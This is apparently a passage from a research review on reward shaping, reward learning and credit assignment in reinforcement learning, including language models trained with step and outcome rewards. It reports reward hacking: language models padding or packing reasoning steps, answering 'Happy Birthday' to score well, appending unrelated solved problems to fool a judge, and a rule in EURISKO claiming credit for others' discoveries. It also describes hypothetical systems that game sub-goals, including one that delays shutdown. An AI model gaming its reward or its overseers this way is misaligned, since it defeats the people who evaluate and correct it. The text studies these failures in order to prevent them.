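Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured what this does in practice. Their agent crosses a 9×9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner and sees only a small patch of the grid around it. In one task, a wall with a single opening blocks the way. In the other, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Within each task, they changed only the reward and the size of the view, and they trained the agent ten times for each combination, for a total of 160 runs.

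Khabibullaev and Dandekar deliberately repeated the bicycle mistake in one reward. It gave a bonus for every step that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells was worth about 2 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. When the same distances were used as a potential instead, 17 of 20 runs learned.

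Even in that form, straight-line distance gave no clear speed-up, because it often rewards moving toward the barrier instead of the gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path did better. On the lava task with the larger view, the average success rate over training was 0.84 with the shortest-path potential, 0.56 with no shaping and 0.45 with the straight-line potential.

Shaping also made the agent die more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, it died in lava in 22.5% of episodes without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. The cause is the rule that the potential must be 0 at every ending, including death. The potentials here rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway to the goal, a step into lava gives about +0.5 in shaping reward, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12.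 Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same total whether the agent dies or arrives, so dying is never the best policy, but the agent has to die many times to learn that, and each death would damage a physical robot.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not explain one failure. On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential went into loops and never learned, although every unshaped run did. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. They tried to fix this by raising the potential by a constant, which turned the small bonus for standing still into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They tested only two small tasks and one learning algorithm with fixed settings, so the failure rates may not carry over to other systems. The results do show that a shaping reward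 with the guarantee can make learning worse.

### A wrong reward underneath

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies for the base reward, even if that reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wants. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested this case with a cleaning robot on a 5×5 grid. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, while the true objective counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. Across 20 layouts, a hand-written policy that always covers dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0, and one that always delivers it to the bin averaged 23.9, so the sensor cannot separate the two methods.

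Osei then trained a network on changes in the sensor's score, with a shaping potential based on the distance to the nearest dirt or, when the robot was carrying some, to the bin. The trained robot reached a sensor score of 23 and delivered nothing. The shaping added no incentive to hide dirt, but it didn't remove the existing one. A second robot, trained with demonstrations of genuine cleaning and penalties for covering dirt and for ending the episode with dirt on board, delivered two of the four units. Osei had to know both tricks to penalise them. All this training used one fixed layout.

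### Potentials from vision-language models

Designing a good potential usually takes an expert. Müller and Kudenko instead get theirs from a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. They describe the goal in a sentence, show the model pairs of images from the robot's own attempts, and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns from the answers to score single images, and its score, mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9, is the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, so the robot still gains by finishing, even though it gives up the potential. The system repeats the process as the robot reaches new situations.

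The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Their accuracy on test images from seven tasks ranged from 48% to 75%. Always choosing the same position would score about 50%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, although the experimenters had shown every pair in both orders.

Shaping with these answers still sped up learning, compared with the final reward alone, on the five tasks where the labels were better than chance, and it helped slightly on the two where they were not. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, learns from the same kind of answers but adds the resulting score directly to the reward. It did about as well on two tasks, but on three others it interfered with learning and could lead to inferior policies. Müller and Kudenko also tested replacing the model with labels of known accuracy. The robot learned faster as accuracy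 rose, with clear gains from 60% upward, and still learned the task when every label was wrong.

So an unreliable judge can damage the final policy when its score is used as the reward, but mainly affects the speed of learning when its score is used as a potential. This advantage depends on a correct base reward. In these experiments, the simulator tracked exactly when the microwave door was open. A real kitchen would need a sensor to detect this.

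The guarantee is also hard to keep in larger systems. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) rewards language-model agents for progress on web tasks, but it does not use strict potential-based shaping because good potential functions are rarely available in such settings.

### Treating means as ends

Marklund and colleagues find that when a designer rewards a sub-goal in the ordinary way, without the subtraction, even a small reward is enough to produce the worst possible behaviour in some environments.

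They compare the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ of each state under the best policy. A proxy $\hat r$ *conflates* the two if, after rescaling, it is a mixture of them:

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad c > 0,\quad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The constants $c$ and $k$ allow for a change of units and a shift of the zero point, and neither changes which policy is best. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 1$, the proxy counts the whole value of a state as reward.

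Their example has three states. In the common state, where the agent spends most of its time, the reward is 0. If it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal state, where the reward is a large number $M$. After that it returns to the common state. Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its long-run average reward per step and define $V_*$ relative to that average, so only differences between states matter.

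Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A designer wants to encourage the agent to pass through the intermediate state, so the proxy reward there is 1 instead of −1.

| | Common state | Intermediate state | Goal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
| Value, relative to the common state | 0 | 18.6 | 19.8 |
| Proxy reward | 0 | 1 | 20 |

A full trip takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Over the trip, the agent earns 21 in proxy reward (about 0.21 per step) and 19 in true reward (about 0.19 per step). If the agent stays in the intermediate state, it earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, nearly five times as much, but its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get.

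By the definition above, this proxy has a degree of conflation of only about 0.10. Staying is already the best policy at a degree of about 0.06, which corresponds to a proxy reward of roughly 0.2 in the intermediate state, or 1% of the reward at the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally for this example that, for any minimum degree of conflation, an agent that maximises the proxy will get an average true reward of −1 if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

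They identify two features of the environment that make this possible. The goal state has a high reward, but the agent can't return to it often. The intermediate state has a high value and a reward well below average, and the agent can occupy it without limit. The problem disappears without the first feature. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5, a trip would take four steps on average and earn 5.25 per step in proxy reward, so the agent would keep going to the goal.

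Potential-based shaping would have been safe here too. The designer's proxy adds 2 to the reward for every step in the intermediate state. If the designer instead makes that 2 a potential and leaves out discounting, as suits a long-run average, the agent gains 2 on arrival, loses 2 on departure and gets nothing extra for staying, so each step spent there still earns −1. The value function is therefore the ideal potential, but using it directly as a reward is disastrous in this environment. Yudkowsky's rule from the last section, against promoting a sub-goal to a top-level goal, rests on the same reasoning, and the example shows that a bonus as small as 2 per step can do the damage.

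### Learning the mistake from people's choices

A designer who writes a reward by hand can subtract the potential, but the mistake is harder to avoid when a program infers the reward from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine that Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and wants to be healthy. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

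In the usual method of reward learning, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. The program assumes that people add up the rewards inside each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how well placed the agent is when the clip ends. For a clip $h$ that passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_T$, they write

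$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big), \qquad G(h) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns a difference in score into a probability. The usual method has no $V_*$ term, so it has to attribute everything to reward. Suppose two clips begin in the common state and last one step, and one ends in the intermediate state while the other stays put. People who know the environment will almost always prefer the first, because it brings the agent close to the goal. The program can explain this only by giving the intermediate state a high reward.

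Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data of this kind and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant, which is conflation of degree 1. In the example with $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the learned reward is 18.6 per step for staying in the intermediate state and about 0.38 for making the trips, so the agent stays and earns −1. For this $\epsilon$, the same happens whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward becomes a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to be severely misaligned as well.

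The assumption about people has some support. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, which found that people giving feedback often rate an action by how it compares with the best one available, not by its immediate reward. Bradley Knox and colleagues showed in 2024 that using an exact version of this rating as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But when they used learned approximations of it, agents did poorly in a set of test environments.

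### The ladder, and the limits of the result

The clearest case in a trained system comes from Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who in 2018 trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from people. Marklund and colleagues describe what happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder. Completing the level ends the game, so the agent could collect the reward for completion only once, but it could keep collecting reward on the ladder. It stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

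In *Private Eye*, another of the games, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, without catching him. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward was also high for nearly catching him. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate error, so this game is less clear evidence for their account than the ladder example.

Their other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists a compulsion for one minute. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist could earn the most reward by asking for one-minute exercises for ever. In another case, people want a system to shut down, and the learned reward is high for steps towards shutdown. The system could then stay on to keep taking those steps. This differs from the more familiar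 worry that a system will avoid shutdown because it must be running to achieve some other goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem on slight conflation only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect that real learned rewards will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value, so the formal definition may not apply even where people's expectations have clearly influenced the reward. A developer who noticed the therapist's one-minute exercises would correct them, but Marklund and colleagues point out that the system might then settle on another sub-goal that needs its own correction. They would prefer a method that separates ends from means in people's choices. This method would have to be quite accurate, since in the worked example a mixture with 6% value is enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state.

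## Dividing reward among steps and among parts of a system

In the last section, agents got stuck on sub-goals because designers rewarded those sub-goals separately. A designer can instead give one reward for the final result and use the learning algorithm to estimate what contributed to it. Suppose three cleaning robots work overnight and receive a single reward equal to the number of clean rooms in the morning. The algorithm has to divide this reward among thousands of wheel movements, and also among the three robots. Both are forms of the *credit assignment problem*. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) quotes Marvin Minsky's description of this problem as "how to distribute the credit of success among the multitude of decisions involved".

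A good division gives each step or robot a share that it can raise only by raising the system's total reward. If there is another way to raise the share, training will tend to find it. Ideally, the shares also add up to that total. Shares for steps that follow one another can meet both conditions, but shares for robots that work at the same time sometimes can't.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

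Much recent work on dividing reward over time involves language models that solve maths problems. The model writes a solution in steps, and a program compares the final answer with the known one. An *outcome reward* depends only on this comparison, while a *process reward* scores the intermediate steps. For a problem $x$, steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, defines them as

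$$R_{\text{out}} = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ is correct}\}, \qquad R_{\text{proc}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

A common way to use an outcome reward is to sample a group of solutions to the same problem and give every word in a solution the same credit. That credit is the solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, each word in those two gets about +1.73, and each word in the other six gets about −0.58. When one slip makes a ten-step solution wrong, the nine sound steps get negative credit too. If all eight solutions are wrong, every word gets 0 credit, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

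A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step, so it can identify mistaken steps. Its training data is expensive: *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) notes that the most widely used human-labelled set took 800,000 step labels to cover 12,000 problems. Its scores are also less trustworthy than a check of the answer. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine outcome and process rewards, describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to exploit when the checker is sound, and process rewards as denser but prone to bias and reward hacking.

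*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), finds that step scores often work better than whole-solution scores for picking the best of several finished solutions. The advantage is less clear when the scores serve as the training reward, and reward hacking can be severe. A likely reason is that each training update moves the model towards whatever the scorer rates highly, whereas a model that only produces solutions for selection hasn't adapted to the scorer.

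Liu and colleagues also note that a step score can either indicate whether the step is correct or estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from there. The second is a value, so a designer who adds up such estimates as rewards makes the mistake that Marklund and colleagues described.

### Why adding up step scores fails

Suppose a solution has four steps, with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8, because the last step contains an error. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. Without discounting, the four steps get 1.9, 1.0, 0.1 and −0.8, so training makes the first three more likely even though the solution fails. The model can also raise the sum by adding easy steps. If the solution's credit is its lowest score instead, padding gains nothing:

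| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| The original four steps | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| The same, with ten more steps scoring 0.9 | 10.9 | −0.8 |
| Only the first three steps | 2.7 | 0.9 |

Cheng and colleagues compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model, using about 8,000 maths problems and a scorer trained on human step labels. When step rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five maths tests had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. In one solution from training, the first three steps set up the problem and the next six did the calculation, with errors. Summing made the set-up steps more likely and the faulty calculation less likely, which led to behaviour that Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving".

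Their method, PURE, credits every step up to the worst one with the worst step's score, and gives later steps nothing. It does this by changing each score $r_i$ before the usual summing:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction weights lower scores more heavily. With $T = 0.1$, the value used in the experiments, the −0.8 in the example gets almost all the weight. The changed scores then add up to about −0.8, with or without the ten extra steps.

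Training with the minimum was stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of the model trained on step scores alone averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on answer checks alone. It also reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in about 30% as many training steps. Combining step scores on every problem with answer checks on a tenth of them raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of the combination's five-point lead over answer checks alone came from a single 40-question test, where it scored 82.5% compared with 60%. The combination also led by about three to four points on two other base models.

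As the last row of the table shows, using the minimum doesn't stop a model from raising its lowest score by leaving out the difficult step. Something close to this happened at training step 270 of the run with step scores alone, when the step reward rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer judges each step without seeing what comes next, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied on step scores alone. Checking some of the answers prevented it, since an empty reply is never correct.

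Checking answers did not always prevent training from collapsing. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, a run collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive solutions that the checker accepted as correct. They tried giving such solutions a reward of 0, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition detector missed.

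### Padding and packing

Rahman and colleagues found that small changes to the formula for step rewards could produce opposite kinds of hacking. Their judge is a language model that marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the verdict $y$, which is 0 or 1, with the fraction of steps marked correct, $k/n$:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

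Adding trivial steps raises the fraction of correct steps. A wrong solution with one bad step earns 0.379 if it has 19 steps and 0.390 if it has 39. The difference is tiny, but the algorithm divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so when every solution to a problem is wrong, small differences like this determine what the model learns. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, the model solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and later took 39 steps for the same problem, splitting simple additions into several calculations. Of the four ways they tried to use the judge's marks, this reward gave the lowest test accuracy.

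Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, which should have removed the incentive to add unnecessary steps. The model responded by packing its whole solution into one step, which earned the full reward of 1/1. It kept earning credit because the judge tended to mark the opening of that step as correct.

A third formula changed a step's credit only when the mark on that step agreed with the verdict on the solution. Steps marked correct gained credit in accepted solutions, and steps marked incorrect lost credit in rejected ones. This version had the highest average accuracy on three tests, 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every word got the same credit based on the verdict alone. But without a penalty for extra steps, solutions again kept getting longer, and the judge missed most of the errors in them.

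In the main result of *ScalePRM*, a model trained with the judge averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, against 43.9% for a model trained by checking known answers. The judge considered every step before its verdict, but the reward used only the verdict, so this result is not evidence for dividing credit among steps. Having the judge mark steps also made little difference by itself. On the three tests, models trained with a judge that marked steps averaged 34.0%, against 33.5% for those trained with a judge that gave only a verdict. The average rose to 41.1% when the judge also explained each mark.

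In early runs, the model also exploited the judge's verdict. It attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge accepted the whole text, so the training reward rose to its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

### Results in favour of step rewards

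Two studies from 2026 report clearer gains from step rewards. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem of wrong solutions that read well. In their example, a model had to find the largest possible value of

$$\frac{wx+xy+yz}{w^2+x^2+y^2+z^2}$$

for positive numbers. The answer is $(1+\sqrt5)/4$, about 0.81. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and got 0.75, but it argued so smoothly from there that its steps earned an average score of 0.736.

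Their method keeps the answer check as the main reward and adds the step score as a bonus. For wrong solutions, it first subtracts the average step score of all wrong solutions to the same problem. That average was 0.643 here, so the bonus shrank to 0.093. Correct solutions keep their full step score. A small model trained this way solved 74.9% of the problems in a standard set of 500, compared with 69.7% for a model that was trained on answer checks alone and sampled twice as many solutions per problem.

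The subtraction reduces noise, but because it applies only to wrong solutions, it also removes a steady push towards them, which is probably the more important effect. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it only reduces noise and leaves the average direction of training unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the same amount from every solution. When every solution in a group is wrong, the answer check gives no positive or negative credit, but the model still learns to prefer the wrong solution that reads best.

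Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a larger gain with a very small model on primary-school word problems. The model answered 33.1% correctly before training, 53.8% after training on outcomes and 63.7% after training on steps. The researchers rewarded each step whose result matched a calculation in a reference solution, without using a learned scorer, and penalized solutions more than one and a half times as long as the reference. This kind of step reward is harder to exploit than a learned one, but it requires a worked solution to every problem.

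But the written reasoning got worse. In a sample of 45 problems, about 10 of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 18 of the outcome-trained model's. Its solutions also differed more from the reference length, by 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6. The paper's abstract states the opposite on both points. A mixture with 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the outcome did better on both measures and still answered 61.1% of the problems correctly. Reversing the weights lowered accuracy to 49.3%, below that of training on outcomes alone. These results come from one model and one type of problem.

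### Rules that pay each other

The steps of a solution all come from one network, but in a system made of separate parts that learn from their own rewards, a part can gain by taking credit from the others. Douglas Lenat saw this in the early 1980s with EURISKO, a program of rules of thumb that proposed new concepts and rules. Each rule had a numerical worth, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery. One of the first rules EURISKO wrote soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat found that it searched for valuable discoveries by other rules and added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could edit the program's code, including any safeguard in it, so he moved part of the code to a protected level that they couldn't change.

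John Holland's *bucket brigade*, also from the 1980s, has no list of contributors to edit. Rules compete to act by bidding a fraction of their strength, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted before it. For example, one rule might take the cleaning robot from the corridor to the kitchen door, a second from the door to the stain, and a third through the cleaning. Each rule starts with a strength of 5 and bids a tenth of it, and cleaning the stain earns 1. The first rule pays its bid to the system.

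| | Corridor rule | Door rule | Cleaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| After 1 pass | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| After 2 passes | 5 | 5.05 | 5.95 |
| After 3 passes | 5.005 | 5.14 | 6.36 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Credit moves back one rule per pass, as in temporal-difference learning, with bids serving as the values. In the limit, every rule bids 1, so each pays out exactly what it receives. A rule that leads nowhere pays its bid and receives nothing, so it loses strength and stops winning.

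In the 1990s, Eric Baum turned this idea into a stricter economy, the *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Its first rule is that money is conserved, so the program's agents can pass it to one another, but new money comes only from the outside reward. Its second rule establishes property rights. One agent at a time owns the world, and only that agent can change it. Each owner buys the world at auction from the previous owner, then sells it to the highest bidder in the next auction.

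An agent therefore profits only by earning reward or by leaving the world in a state that another agent will pay more for. If it buys at 0.6, moves the robot closer to the stain and sells at 0.8, it makes 0.2. An agent that buys at 0.6 and does nothing can expect to sell at about 0.6, so a rule like EURISKO's credit-taker would gain nothing. An agent that makes things worse sells at a loss and eventually runs out of money. If money were not conserved, two agents could sell the world back and forth at rising prices and both appear successful. Baum argued that Holland's systems lacked proper property rights, because several rules could be active at once and collect payment for the same result.

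The same method can divide credit among reasoning steps. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem before it writes anything, and its chance after each of four steps is 50%, 50%, 90% and 100%. If each step is rewarded with the change in the chance of success, the steps get 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.1. The second step gets 0 because it was padding. The rewards add up to 0.7, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting chance (0.3). This is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential. A real scorer can only estimate the chances, but as long as the last figure comes from checking the answer, a wrong estimate at an intermediate step moves credit between steps without changing the total.

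### When several parts act at once

Baum's property rights require the agents to take turns, which doesn't suit three robots cleaning different rooms at the same time. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* for such cases. Let $G$ be the reward for the whole team. Robot $i$ receives the difference between the team's result and what the result would have been without it:

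$$D_i = G(\text{all}) - G(\text{all without } i)$$

Suppose robots 1 and 2 both clean the kitchen while robot 3 cleans the bedroom, and each clean room is worth 1, so $G = 2$. Without robot 1, robot 2 would still have cleaned the kitchen, so $G$ would still be 2 and robot 1's difference reward is 0. Robot 2's difference reward is 0 for the same reason. Without robot 3, the bedroom would have stayed dirty and $G$ would be 1, so robot 3's difference reward is 1.

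The team would do better if robot 1 went to the dirty attic, since $G$ would rise to 3. How much robot 1 gains by going depends on the reward scheme:

| Reward for each robot | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 1's gain from moving to the attic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in a room that gets cleaned | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An equal share of $G$ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| The whole of $G$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
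| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second term of $D_i$ describes a world without robot $i$, so the robot's actions can't change it. If the other robots act as before, any action that raises robot $i$'s difference reward raises $G$ by the same amount.

Giving every robot the whole of $G$ has this property too, but it works badly in large teams. If 99 other robots each add a clean room on about half of all nights, the total varies with a standard deviation of about 5 rooms, so the effect of one robot's own room is hard to detect. Subtracting the value $G$ would have had without that robot removes the variation that the others cause.

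The difference rewards in the example add up to 1, although the team earned 2, because they don't divide a fixed total. Requiring the robots' rewards to add up to the team's can lead a robot to choose the wrong room. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 and the attic 1, as in the household example from the first section, and robots in the same room split its reward equally. If one robot is already cleaning the kitchen, a second earns 1.5 by joining it but only 1 by cleaning the attic, so it joins. The robots' shares add up to the team's reward, but the team earns 3 instead of the 4 it would earn if they cleaned both rooms. With difference rewards, the second robot gets 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the attic, so it cleans the attic.

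Difference rewards measure the effect of removing only one robot at a time. Robots 1 and 2 both get 0 in the kitchen, although the kitchen would stay dirty if both left. If two robots have to push together to open a jammed door, each gets full credit for everything behind it. Calculating these rewards also requires working out what would have happened without each robot, which usually takes a simulator or a learned estimate. Jakob Foerster and colleagues used a learned estimate in 2018 to train teams of units in the strategy game *StarCraft*. Their method, COMA, compares the expected team result of a unit's action with the average over the other actions it might have taken.

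### Managers and workers

In 1993, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed *feudal reinforcement learning*, which assigns credit through a hierarchy of managers and workers. A manager sets a sub-goal, and a worker learns how to reach it. Workers can have workers of their own. They tested the idea in a maze divided into smaller and smaller squares, where the manager of each larger square directed the managers of the smaller squares inside it.

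Their principle of *reward hiding* keeps the top-level reward from the worker. The worker earns its reward for reaching its sub-goal, even if the sub-goal turns out to be useless, and earns nothing if it fails, even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted. If the manager sends the cleaning robot's worker to a kitchen that is already clean, the worker is still rewarded for getting there, because punishing it would make it worse at reaching kitchens. Only the manager's return suffers, since the manager made the bad choice.

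*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a modern version called Director, which learns from camera images. Director first learns a model of its surroundings that compresses what the camera shows into a list of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, the manager chooses a goal in this compressed form, and the worker earns reward for making the current state resemble it. Only the manager receives the task reward, plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

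The arrangement helps most when rewards are rare. In one test, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze using a camera on its body, with no reward until it touches the target. Director learned all four mazes, while DreamerV2, a similar system without a manager, learned only the smallest. In another, an agent has to step on up to six coloured pads in the right order before it earns any reward. Director found the order in every version, while DreamerV2 found it only in the three-pad version, and only sometimes. On ordinary tasks that need less planning, Director did well when the worker received none of the task reward, but it fully matched DreamerV2 only when the worker received some of that reward. Hiding all task reward from the worker therefore hurts performance when the manager's instructions are too coarse to convey the details that matter.

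A worker that never sees the task reward will accept any state that counts as reaching its sub-goal, so the measure of success has to be right. Hafner and colleagues had to deal with this in Director. A standard measure of similarity, the cosine, compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, treated as arrows, and ignores their lengths. With this measure, the worker had an incentive to stay in states where all the numbers are close to zero. From there, a tiny change points the arrow in any direction, so the worker could meet almost any goal without going anywhere. Hafner and colleagues changed the measure to

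$$r = \frac{g \cdot s}{\max(\lVert g\rVert, \lVert s\rVert)^2}$$

where $g$ is the goal and $s$ the state that the worker reaches. If the goal has length 10 and the worker reaches a state of length 0.1 in exactly the same direction, the cosine gives the full reward of 1. The corrected measure gives 0.01.

Other mismatches between a sub-goal and its purpose are harder to correct with a formula. In one of Director's tasks, an agent that finds an object is immediately teleported elsewhere, and the manager learned to set the image of the teleport as the goal. This works because finding the object is the only way to produce that image. If there were another way, the worker would earn the same reward for using it. The manager can recover from such a mistake to some extent, because its own return falls and it learns to choose other goals. A hierarchy therefore tolerates a badly chosen sub-goal better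 than a fixed bonus does, but only if the manager's reward reflects the failure and the manager can express a better goal.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that future managers could specify only the part of a state that matters, such as the battery's charge. The worker would then have more freedom in how it reached the goal, but its reward would not depend on anything the manager left out. It could, for example, recharge in the storeroom that locks for the night and still get its full reward.

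Demski and Garrabrant describe the general difficulty as asking a subsystem to do a task without asking it to convince the rest of the system that the task is done. A manager can reward only what it can observe, so a worker can earn the reward either by doing the task or by convincing the manager that it has. Giving the worker the whole top-level goal would defeat the purpose of having sub-goals. They think this problem may be manageable for sub-goals that people design or that an AI system sets explicitly. They worry more about parts that emerge from trial and error, since nobody chose what those parts aim for.

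Demski and Garrabrant also warn against designs that work only while the parts are about equally capable. In their simplified example, one part of an agent forms beliefs about the world, and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may do better by feeding the first part misleading evidence than by improving the world. Similarly, a manager that can recognise a clean floor can supervise a worker that only knows how to clean, but training might also teach the worker what the manager fails to notice. They consider using parts that don't pursue goals at all as one remedy. For example, a house-building agent could search through possible designs for stairs without creating anything whose goal is stairs. They don't regard this as a complete answer, because a powerful enough search can itself produce mesa-optimizers.

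## Evolved drives and designed rewards as stand-ins for the real objective

A worker in Dayan and Hinton's hierarchy never receives the top-level reward, but its manager does. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, but no part of an animal's brain acts as a manager that learns from a count of descendants. The animal learns instead from hunger, pain, sweetness and other signals that tended to correlate with reproduction among its ancestors. A designer can copy this arrangement by training a system on a substitute reward, chosen by how well the system meets the real objective after learning from it.

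### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward function as a search problem. They separate reward from *fitness*, a score for the agent's whole lifetime that the agent never receives. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the best reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{W \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,W\rangle}\,\big[F(h)\big]$$

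The agent $A$ spends a lifetime in a world $W$, learning from the reward function $r$. That lifetime produces a history $h$ of everything the agent observed and did, and $F$ gives the history a fitness score. The two expectations average this score over chance events and over the worlds the agent might face. $R_A$ is the set of reward functions the agent could use, and $r^*$ is the one with the highest average score.

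That set includes the *fitness-based* reward, which is given whenever the agent's fitness goes up, so by definition $r^*$ does at least as well. It took experiments to find out how much better $r^*$ does and what it rewards.

### Paying for water, boxes and novelty

In one experiment, an agent lives on a 6×6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one lifetime to the next. Eating stops the agent being hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and this one gave the highest fitness:

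| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers its reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty of this kind. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents that got too much reward for avoiding thirst didn't eat often enough.

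Another experiment put food in two closed boxes. The food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent learned to find and open boxes that had never contained food. When food appeared, the agent began eating at close to its full rate at once. An agent with the fitness-based reward only then began to learn the connection between boxes and food.

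The largest difference came from a foraging task in the 2010 paper. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent can't see the worm until it reaches that end. After the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent plans with a model learned from experience, but the model bases its predictions only on the agent's current observation. It therefore predicts food where the agent has found food before.

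| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Fitness-based: 1 for eating | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: 0.147 for eating, up to 0.989 for novelty | 408.7 |

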